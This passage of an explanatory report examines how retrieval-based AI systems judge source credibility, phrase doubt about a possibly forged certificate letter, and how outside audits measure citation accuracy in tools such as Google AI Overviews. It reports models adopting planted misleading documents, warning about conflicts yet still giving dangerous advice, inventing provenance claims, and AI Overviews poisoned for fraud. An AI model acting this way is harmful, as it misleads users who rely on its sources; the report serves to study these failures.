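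This ranking is reasonable, but a forged letter labelled as the regulator's would be ranked too high. That is another reason to label the scan with the name of the website that displayed it.

Repetition could also reverse the models' ranking of sources. When two social media users gave one answer in separate tables and a government agency gave the other, all 13 models favoured the users' answer. The reversal came from repeating the table rather than from having more sources. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the models favoured the agency again, and when they showed one user's table twice, the models favoured the user. Three copies of the reseller's letter could therefore outweigh the regulator's register. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. For one small model, further training combined with a prompt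 about credibility removed more than three quarters of the effect.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) asked people and language models to rate the credibility of meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, but the models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve comparisons, apparently because the wording suited him. A forged letter written in official language under a regulator's name could gain credibility with models in the same way.

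Information about a source's credibility can help if it comes from outside the model. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that RAG models handled conflicting evidence better when they received background on the media outlets behind it. In a small trial for *ConflictScore* (2026), the model itself instead judged how trustworthy the documents were before writing a new answer, and its answers' score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

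### Noticing, reporting and acting

A model that relies on a forged letter may have failed in one of three ways. It may not have detected a problem, in which case better evidence in the prompt might help. It may have detected a problem but not told the buyer, which might call for an instruction to report doubts. Or it may have warned the buyer and then answered as if the letter were genuine, which might call for a control on what the system recommends.

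In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether models notice a difference between sources and whether they use it. In one task, two sources give conflicting reports, and the prompt states that one source was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record and which report it would accept. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much each model's choices changed.

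They don't treat either choice as correct, but probability theory favours the source with the better record. If exactly one report is true and nothing else favours either, the odds that this source is right are (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. A good judge would always choose it, so swapping the records should change the choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. The last four columns show how far each change moved the models' choices, in percentage points.

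| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Separate instead of shared evidence | Changing when the event happened | Changing the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 25 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 68 | −14 |
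| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 | 44 | −8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 52 | −44 |

All seven models almost always identified the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol used the better record every time. OpenAI's models improved greatly on this task between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, while Alibaba's Qwen models of the same size did not improve between versions 3.5 and 3.8. GPT-6 Sol's low figure for separate evidence is specific to that task. In another task, whether two speakers relied on one record or two had a much larger effect, of 42 points.

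Only some smaller models often failed to notice which source had the better record. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, identified it 49% of the time. But the prompt stated each source's record, which wouldn't happen with a forged letter. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) used documents whose faults a model had to work out. Adding one misleading document raised the share of research reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Other models had consistently classified these documents as misleading when checking them, so a model could detect the problem if asked to look.

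An operator might therefore put the letter's custody record in the prompt. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that models need instructions for using this kind of information. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 for Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source, as a custody record would, made little further difference. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both models. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

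There is less evidence that models detect a problem with a source but fail to mention it. Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose between two reports, which gave them no opportunity to add a warning. Someone could test for this failure by letting a model answer freely, then asking it in a separate conversation whether the source is reliable.

### When a warning does not change the advice

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models that mention conflicting evidence and then ignore it. They wrote six conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. In each, the user asks a general question, asks a more specific one, asks the model to reconcile conflicting evidence, and finally asks what to do. The system retrieves five documents at every turn and keeps the earlier ones in the prompt. The researchers varied which turns included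 misleading documents.

They measured how often the model acknowledged a conflict at the third turn and how often it gave dangerous advice at the fourth. These were the results with an ordinary prompt and with one that gave the model permission to express uncertainty:

| Model | Acknowledged conflict, ordinary prompt | Dangerous advice, ordinary prompt | Acknowledged conflict, uncertainty permitted | Dangerous advice, uncertainty permitted |
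|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% | 87% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% | 92% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43% | 94% | 92% | 87% |

When allowed to express uncertainty, all three models mentioned conflicts far more often, but only Qwen2.5-7B gave dangerous advice substantially less often. Another prompt, called "source-aware", told models to consider how recent the evidence was. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of dangerous advice fell only to 89%, and the model sometimes deferred to recent documents that falsely claimed authority. This tested how models respond to dates, so it doesn't show how they would respond to labels identifying a document's publisher.

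The percentages for dangerous advice are far too high because the small language models that rated the answers often classified a discussion of a risk as a recommendation to take it. Human raters judged 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's final answers dangerous with the ordinary prompt and 8% when the prompt permitted it to express uncertainty. The figures for acknowledgement are also rough, because a program counted words such as "however".

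The main finding held up when human raters checked it. In four small models, dangerous advice was about equally common whether or not the model had acknowledged the conflict, with differences of at most about 2 percentage points. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of acknowledging answers that were still dangerous rose with model size, from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 91% at 32 billion, though the human raters had few such answers to judge.

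Yu and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem inside Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier that read the model's internal values at the third turn predicted dangerous advice at the fourth with up to 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model represents the danger but fails to act on it. The evidence is weak. The classifier did best at the earliest layer, where the values mostly reflect the words of the prompt, so it may instead have detected which conversations were difficult.

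With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o almost never gave dangerous advice, and the study included no model from 2025 or 2026. The study therefore shows the failure in small open models, but not in current leading ones. GPT-6 Sol's results on source records are encouraging, but that test did not involve giving advice.

If the buyer asks only for the date, a warning can be enough, as with Qwen2.5-14B's doubts about planted dates in the substitution test. If the buyer asks whether to place the order, an answer such as "the letter looks altered, but the certificate is valid until 2027, so go ahead" fails, because the recommendation ignores the warning.

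### Withholding an answer

Since a warning may not affect the model's advice, an operator can let separate software decide whether the system answers at all. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, built such a check. A small model compares the proposed answer with each passage and estimates the probability that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. A second program combines these estimates and labels the evidence as a whole supported, refuted or insufficient. It then calculates

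s = P(supported) − βu,

where u rises when the estimates are uncertain, the passages disagree or part of the answer lacks support, and β sets how much this matters. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and s reaches a chosen threshold.

The check was tested on 4,026 examples made from questions that require facts from more than one passage. When the threshold was set to accept 30% of the answers, 16.4% of the accepted answers lacked sufficient support, compared with 25.9% for a method that averaged the passage scores. At 70%, the figures were 54.6% and 53.5%, so the check no longer had an advantage. It also did poorly on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, where GPT-4o was much better at detecting the bad ones.

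SURE-RAG would probably accept a forged letter that clearly gives 30 June 2027, because it tests whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is authentic. The system might withhold the date if the search also found the regulator's register with a different one, since SURE-RAG counts unresolved conflict as insufficient evidence. But none of the test conditions paired a passage that supported the answer with one that refuted it, and removing the conflict measure from the calculation hardly changed the results. An operator would need to test the check on conflicting sources before relying on it, and would still need a separate authenticity test for a forged letter that nothing else in the collection contradicts.

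## Putting doubt about a source into words

If a system answers despite a doubt about the regulator's letter, it has to tell the buyer what the doubt is. Intelligence analysts have a similar task, because they write for officials who must act on reports without inspecting the sources. In October 2002, US agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that gave levels of confidence without explaining them. National Intelligence University lists it among several estimates from the early 2000s that did this, and calls it the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and written standards followed in 2007.

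### Rules for intelligence analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, now sets these standards in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. (In AI research, "confidence" usually means the probability itself.)

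To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

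In the calculations for the regulator's letter, allowing for a forger with a motive lowered the probability that 2027 is the correct date from 93% to 83%. Both figures are "very likely" on this scale, although the chance of a wrong date more than doubled. The buyer therefore needs to know what the estimate is based on, as well as the term "very likely".

Under ICD 203, a confidence level and a likelihood can't appear in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the certificate is likely to be valid" could mean a probability of 95% or a well-supported 70%. Two sentences are clearer: "The certificate is likely to be valid. Our confidence is low, because the date comes from one scan that the regulator has not confirmed." Confidence and likelihood aren't fully independent, since someone who puts a probability at 99% can hardly have low confidence in it.

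Analysts must also distinguish what their sources contain from their own assumptions, and state any assumption their conclusion depends on. In the buyer's case, the system has a scanned letter that gives the date 30 June 2027. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the regulator wrote the letter.

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), asks analysts to cite the most original source they can use and to add a "source descriptor". This is a brief account of whatever affects the source's quality, which can include its age, access to the facts, motives, expertise and possible deception. If the text names a source, the descriptor should appear in the text too. An AI system that followed this rule could not write "according to the regulator" and leave readers to discover the reseller's role through a link. For complex reports, ODNI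 also encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict one another.

In December 2024, ODNI issued more detailed rules for citing open sources, commercial data and AI-generated material, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research's guide to the rules, when analysts get information from someone other than its original source, they must also cite who created or owns the original, where it is hosted and what has changed. A citation for the letter would name the regulator as the apparent author and the reseller as the host, and mention that software read the date from a scan.

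### Grading the source and the information separately

British naval intelligence developed a more compact system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War. An analyst gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The analyst also gives the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A doubtful report from a usually reliable source is therefore B4.

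The code doesn't suit the regulator's letter. The regulator might deserve an A and the reseller an F, but the code has no grade for whether the regulator wrote the letter. A grader could also give the date a 1 by mistaking copies on three resellers' websites for confirmation.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how 37 US Army captains understood the grades. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The others expected a high grade on one scale to accompany a high grade on the other. When the captains estimated whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. Each captain interpreted the grades fairly consistently across two sessions two weeks apart, but different captains gave the same grade very different probabilities. The consistency may be overstated,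 because Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions for giving incoherent answers.

Samet also describes earlier research on how officers assign the grades. In one Army field exercise, 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is reasonable, because a reliable source is by definition one whose reports usually prove true. But if nearly every report is a B2, the grades do little to help the reader choose between them. In another study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the course's own answers about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on accuracy, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

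Samet suggested replacing both grades with one number for the probability that a report is true. That would make the meaning clearer, but the reader could no longer tell whether the doubt concerned the source or the content. ICD 203 avoids this problem by giving each likelihood term a numerical range and requiring a separate description of the sources.

### Applying the rules to AI systems

The Virginia Tech project behind *Trusting Sources and Machines* started from ICD 203 and explored how a RAG system could convey both uncertainty about the origin and reliability of its documents and the model's confidence in its own synthesis. Its January 2026 summary describes these aims but gives no results.

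Other work suggests that the problem remains open. In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, Air University, a US Air Force unit, poses the research question of how anyone could verify that a model follows ICD 203. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on AI-written intelligence reports against a demanding standard that requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources and a human review. None of the papers it covered showed a system that fully met that standard.

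Models' own choice of words is a poor substitute for such rules. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, meaning a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

### A table for choosing between asserting, hedging and declining

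An operator can instead have software choose how firmly to state each claim. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built such a system around two confidence scores: the average token probability, and how often eight repeated answers agree with the original. The software takes the lower score and combines it with the claim's origin, using this table:

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
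|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | Decline | Strong hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Assert |
| An inference from other facts | Decline | Strong hedge | Mild hedge |
| Something the user said | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Mild hedge |

The system never states an inference without hedging, and never presents what a user told it as its own knowledge. When its confidence is low, it declines to answer from memory but will give a strongly hedged answer from a document. That difference makes sense if the reader can open the document.

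The buyer would need more than this table, because it sorts claims by the kind of source and not by how reliable the source is, so a forged letter and a genuine one share a row. In Cochinescu's test, every retrieved claim had a fixed confidence of 0.80, so the system asserted all of them. The hedges also omit where a claim came from. For example, the system repeats a user's statement as "I believe" followed by the answer, without mentioning that the user supplied it.

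The software can identify each claim's origin because it checks its stored beliefs, the model's memory, the documents and a rule for making inferences separately, in that order. An ordinary RAG system gives the model the question and passages together, so it would need something like the substitution test to fill in the first column.

Cochinescu tested the design on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model with half a billion parameters. The questions covered the capitals of 60 countries, 45 of which the model knew, and the continents that the system could infer from them. Software generated 120 conversations containing questions, statements and corrections. Half of the statements and corrections were false.

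Cochinescu had set pass marks for seven checks before the test, and the system failed four:

- **Matching words to accuracy (two checks).** Strong hedges, mild hedges and assertions stood for confidence of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The gap between these values and actual accuracy had to be at least 0.02 smaller than for systems that always asserted or always hedged. It was 0.25–0.27, against less than 0.04 for always asserting, so the system failed with both confidence scores.
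- **Contradictions.** A version that stored no beliefs had to contradict itself at least 3 percentage points more often than the versions that did. The difference was 2.9 points.
- **Origin.** Ignoring where claims came from had to raise the rate of confident falsehoods by at least 2 percentage points. It raised the rate by 1.2 points, from 1.8% to 3.0%.

Cochinescu blames the first two failures on the measure, with some justification. About 90% of the answers were right, so a system that asserted everything happened to match the value of 0.9. But the table also caused a real problem, because the mildly hedged answers, mostly inferences about continents, were right 96.8% of the time. A reader who took those hedges seriously would have doubted some of the system's best answers.

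After seeing these results, Cochinescu added the AUC (also called the AUROC), which doesn't depend on the three values. Here it is the probability that a correct answer gets firmer wording than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.66 when the table used only agreement between repeated answers, but 0.41 when it used only token probability, meaning wrong answers tended to get the firmer wording. The model gave high token probabilities to some false capitals, so the system asserted them, while the table kept accurate inferences at a mild hedge. With token probability, 80% of the system's assertions were right, compared with 96% of its mild hedges.

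Even the direction of these results is uncertain, because all 120 conversations reuse the same 60 facts. When Cochinescu allowed for this, the 95% interval was 0.30 to 0.57 for token probability and 0.45 to 0.89 for agreement, and both include chance level. A simpler rule that used both confidence scores and ignored origin had an AUC of 0.72, versus 0.65 for the full table, though that difference may also be due to chance.

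A test this small can show that a reasonable-looking table may put hedges on the wrong answers, so any such table is worth testing before use. It can't establish which confidence score works better in a leading model. It also had no human readers, so it can't show whether the wording would help a buyer.

### How readers respond

Well-placed hedges can help people reject mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers knew which of an AI system's statements were wrong and hedged only those. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones barely changed.

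No working system has that knowledge. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them were on wrong statements. People accepted those statements less often, by about 16 percentage points, but their acceptance of the correct statements it had hedged fell by 37 points. For every hundred hedges, people stopped accepting about 11 wrong statements and 11 correct ones. The changes were not statistically significant, so this is only a rough estimate. As with warnings about claim origin, whether such hedges are worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed error does than a false alarm.

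Acceptance of the wrong statements that the system failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%. This may also be chance, but it resembles the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which the effect persists even after people learn how the labelling works. A system that warns about some sources should therefore also show which of the others it has checked, so that readers don't assume every source without a warning is reliable.

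Citations can increase trust without prompting anyone to check them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Copilot in Microsoft's web browser. The participants trusted answers with citations more but felt no need to open the citations. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which wouldn't help a buyer whose source is a forgery. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. ChatGPT's users checked references most, but they moved the pointer over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%, so a doubt that appears only after a click would reach few buyers.

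Labels also strongly influence readers. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated the accuracy of headlines with labels attributed to ChatGPT, ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Their ratings closely followed the labels, although the size of the effect varied with their political views. A mistaken "verified" label on the regulator's letter could therefore do more harm than no label.

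There is less evidence on whether readers grow numb to warnings about sources. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that people stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. They may also take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. A single experiment can easily miss numbness, because the participants have only just met the warning. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) expresses the effect of a tool after repeated use as

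τ = δ + Δ,

where δ is its immediate effect and Δ is the change that comes from habit. If a new warning makes 30% more buyers contact the regulator, but habit later removes 25 percentage points of that, a one-day experiment would report the 30 and the operator would end up with 5.

The buyer may also be more careful than the people in these experiments, because someone about to spend money has more reason to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research uses general-knowledge or fact-checking questions, not people's own queries.

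### Four sentences about the letter

A vague hedge for the buyer's answer might be "This information may be inaccurate. Please verify important details." Each alternative below assumes that the system has found a different problem.

| Doubt | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | "A reseller's website shows a letter in the regulator's name that gives 30 June 2027, but we have not asked the regulator whether it wrote the letter." |
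| Integrity | "The reseller's copy of the letter gives 30 June 2027, but an archived copy from 2025 gives 30 June 2025, so someone may have changed the date." |
| Source reliability | "The regulator confirms that it wrote this letter, but it took the date of 30 June 2027 from a testing company and did not check it." |
| Claim origin | "The date of 30 June 2027 may not come from the letter cited here, because the model gave the same date after we changed the one in the letter." |

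Each sentence helps the buyer decide what to do next. After reading the one about source reliability, for example, the buyer would go to the testing company rather than the regulator. The vague hedge fits all four problems equally well, and it also fits a letter with nothing wrong. If it appears under every answer, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives the buyer no evidence about whether this letter has a problem.

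Under ICD 203, the likelihood belongs in a separate sentence, such as "The certificate very likely expires on 30 June 2027". The answer should include that sentence only if the calculation supports it. With the integrity problem, the calculation probably wouldn't support it, and the answer should begin with the conflict between the two copies. If the buyer has asked whether to place the order, the answer could add, "Wait for the regulator's reply before you order."

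The evidence for this wording is indirect. A proper test would give buyers the same answer with either the vague hedge or one of the four sentences, and count how many contacted the right organisation. It should run for months and include genuine letters to measure how often the warnings put buyers off a sound purchase.

### Too much detail

One objection is that readers want an answer, not a history of the document. Each of the four sentences is about three times as long as the vague hedge, and an answer with ten sources could need ten such sentences. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed disclosures about AI use in news made readers check sources more but lowered their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they said they preferred the detail. An operator therefore has a commercial reason to keep its warnings vague.

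The system can leave out doubts that would not affect the decision. In the earlier calculations, a buyer who needed a 90% probability of 2027 could place the order even if the regulator's error rate doubled, so the answer could omit doubt about that rate. Doubt about authenticity could reverse the decision, so it belongs in the first few lines. ICD 206 similarly requires enough information to judge the sources, but not an exhaustive list.

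The system can provide the remaining details on request. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that open in small steps, from an excerpt to the evidence in the works that the source cites. People who used them to revise AI-written claims produced substantially better revisions than people who could chat with the papers, with about the same effort. But their task required them to examine sources. Most readers won't open the extra details, so a doubt that could change a reader's decision has to be in the answer itself.

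### Invented accounts of provenance

A more serious objection is that a model can invent its account of where an answer came from along with the answer itself. It can generate "We compared the letter with the regulator's register" as easily as it generates the date. In the University of Waterloo's *Know your source*, computer scientist Joel Rorseth warns that a model's explanations and citations may themselves be made up. A specific false statement is also worse than a vague hedge, because it gives the buyer a reason to stop checking.

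The safest approach is for software to write these sentences from the custody record, using fixed templates. If the record contains "Confirmation from the regulator: not requested", the software inserts the authenticity sentence, and the model can't change it. Small differences in wording matter here because "We could not confirm the letter" would suggest that somebody had tried.

Cochinescu's system used a template of this kind for admitting mistakes. It could write "I was wrong" only if its log contained a matching change of belief, and all 42 of the changes it marked as acknowledged passed this check. But the template then added "I said" and the old answer, and in 10 of the 31 displayed admissions, the system had not given that answer earlier in the conversation. The log recorded the system's beliefs but not what it had told the user. A template therefore needs a record to support each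 part of its sentence. For example, "The regulator confirms that it wrote this letter" requires an entry showing who asked, when, and what the regulator replied.

Templates prevent the model from inventing a check, but if one of the operator's employees enters "confirmed" without contacting the regulator, the software will produce a clear, specific and false sentence.

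## Auditing citations from outside the system

An outside auditor can't catch a false entry like that without seeing the operator's records. But anyone can ask a public AI system questions, open the pages it cites, and count how often they support its answers.

### How to run the audit

1. Choose the questions before seeing any answers, preferably at random from a list of what real users ask.
2. Ask each question in a fresh session, and save the answer, its citations and the time.
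3. Split each answer into claims that can be right or wrong separately.
4. Open and save every cited page straight away.
5. Judge whether the page supports the claim.
6. Have at least two people judge a sample of the claims separately, and report how often they agree.
7. Publish the questions, answers, saved pages and judgements.

Suppose the buyer's system answers that the regulator issued the certificate in 2024 and that it expires on 30 June 2027. If the cited page confirms only the year of issue, it supports the first claim but not the expiry date. An auditor who judged the answer as a whole would miss that difference.

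Models now do most of this work in large audits, so people have to check the models. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both to split answers into claims and to judge those claims. Two people then checked how it had split 100 answers. Of the 1,379 claims it produced, 24 broke the splitting rules. It also left out 273 facts, about one in six of those in the answers, so the audit never tested them.

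Simple percentages can exaggerate how well two judges agree. If each accepts 89% of claims at random, they will still agree on about 80% of them (0.89² + 0.11²). Auditors therefore usually report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Two judge models can agree on a wrong verdict. For example, both may miss a changed year, which is a common weakness of automatic support checkers. An auditor can test for this by mixing in claims with altered dates and counting how many the judges reject.

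### How many claims to check

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

independent claims. With an expected rate of 11% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0979 / 0.0004, or about 940. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 3,760.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because one outdated page can make several of them wrong. The auditor should therefore multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of claims per answer. The correlation ρ is 0 if claims from one answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if claims from one answer are always all right or all wrong. Xu and colleagues' answers averaged 12.9 claims each. At that average, the auditor would need about 2,060 claims from 160 answers if ρ = 0.1, and about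 4,300 claims from 333 answers if ρ = 0.3.

The results suggest that errors cluster within answers. If errors were independent, an answer with 13 claims would have no unsupported claims about 22% of the time, but 41.9% of the answers had none. Differences in answer length explain part of this gap. An auditor can estimate ρ from a small pilot, or avoid the clustering problem by checking one random claim from each of 940 answers and giving longer answers more weight. The second option is often faster, since collecting an answer takes seconds and reading a cited page can take minutes.

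### Audits of answers about the news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early baseline from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The center's researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked the tools to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

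Search Engine Land reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links. Some tools also cited copies of an article instead of the original, much as the buyer's system cited the reseller. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations. Companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so these figures don't show how AI search performs now.

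The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a broader test with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Professional journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three each had them in fewer than 25%. Major inaccuracies, including outdated information, appeared in 20% of all the answers.

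The assistants had improved somewhat. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers in a February 2025 BBC study had significant problems, compared with 37% in the new study. The new study's overall rate was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the questions.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries and received 7,583 overviews. They compared 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with one another.

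With so many claims, the sampling error is well below one percentage point, but other uncertainties are larger. The researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%.

Errors by the judging model could push the rate in the other direction. People checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of five labels, and agreed with 98. The other two overstated the support for a claim. But 20 verdicts is a small sample for the label "clear", which covers 85% of all claims. If one in 20 of the accepted claims were unsupported, the true rate would be about 15%.

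The most thorough recent medical audit found much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. They sent the questions between September 16 and 18, 2026, and Google returned 3,481 overviews. A model called HallOumi classified only 47.1% of 12,175 cited statements as supported.

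HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 51 of the 67 that people accepted and 3 of the 33 that people rejected, which gives a kappa of 0.61. An auditor can use these rates to correct the result:

corrected share = (measured share − false acceptances) / (true acceptances − false acceptances)

= (0.471 − 3/33) / (51/67 − 3/33) = 0.567.

The corrected share of supported statements is therefore 56.7%. Even with thousands of statements, the 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 that people checked. An auditor with more time should check more statements by hand rather than collect more answers.

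A third audit checked whether references identified the right paper. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were pure inventions. In 77% of them, a valid PubMed number led to a different paper, an error that software testing only whether links work would have missed. In a sample that experts had judged, a checker built on a language model caught 60 of 62 problematic references and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208.

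### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Xu and colleagues found that health was Google's best category, with about 5% of claims unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues studied the same product in the same year and put the figure at about 43%.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the other study asked simpler questions and used a different judge. Both explanations are reasonable, but the effects seem too small to explain the gap. In their own data, support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and correcting for HallOumi's strictness added about ten points.

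The two audits also differed in which pages counted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page attached to that particular claim. If Google attached the wrong one of eight citations to a correct claim, the claim would pass the first audit and fail the second. The second rule matters more to the buyer because it tests whether a reader who clicks the citation will find the evidence.

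The audits also treated missing evidence differently. Agnoli and colleagues excluded a statement if they couldn't open one of its cited pages and the others didn't support it. They also excluded 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting those as failures would raise the corrected failure rate from 43% to about 60%. Xu and colleagues' health result comes from only 74 overviews.

| Audit | Date | What counted as a failure | Rate |
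|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | March 2025 | The tool misidentified an article | Over 60% of queries |
| EBU and BBC | October 2025 | Journalists found a significant sourcing problem | 31% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | The pages cited in the overview did not consistently support the claim | 11% of claims |
| Yesil Science, on Shin and colleagues | August 2026 | The reference was problematic, usually because it led to another paper | 11.5–29.6% of references |
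| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | No page attached to the statement supported it | 43% of cited statements, after correction |

The last column can't show whether citations improved until spring 2026 and then got worse, because each row counts something different. An auditor has to keep the questions, rules and judge the same to measure a trend, as the BBC partly did, or to compare products.

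### Pages written to be cited

A system can also achieve a high support rate while repeating claims from deceptive websites. ProPublica investigated Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a registered company whose website appears to be fictional, down to the job postings. When the reporter searched for an award the website said the company had won, Google's AI Overview listed the company among the award's "notable recipients" and praised the company's rapid expansion. An audit of support would count such a claim as a success if the citation led to the company's website.

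Others have allegedly used the same weakness for fraud. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported FBI allegations that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

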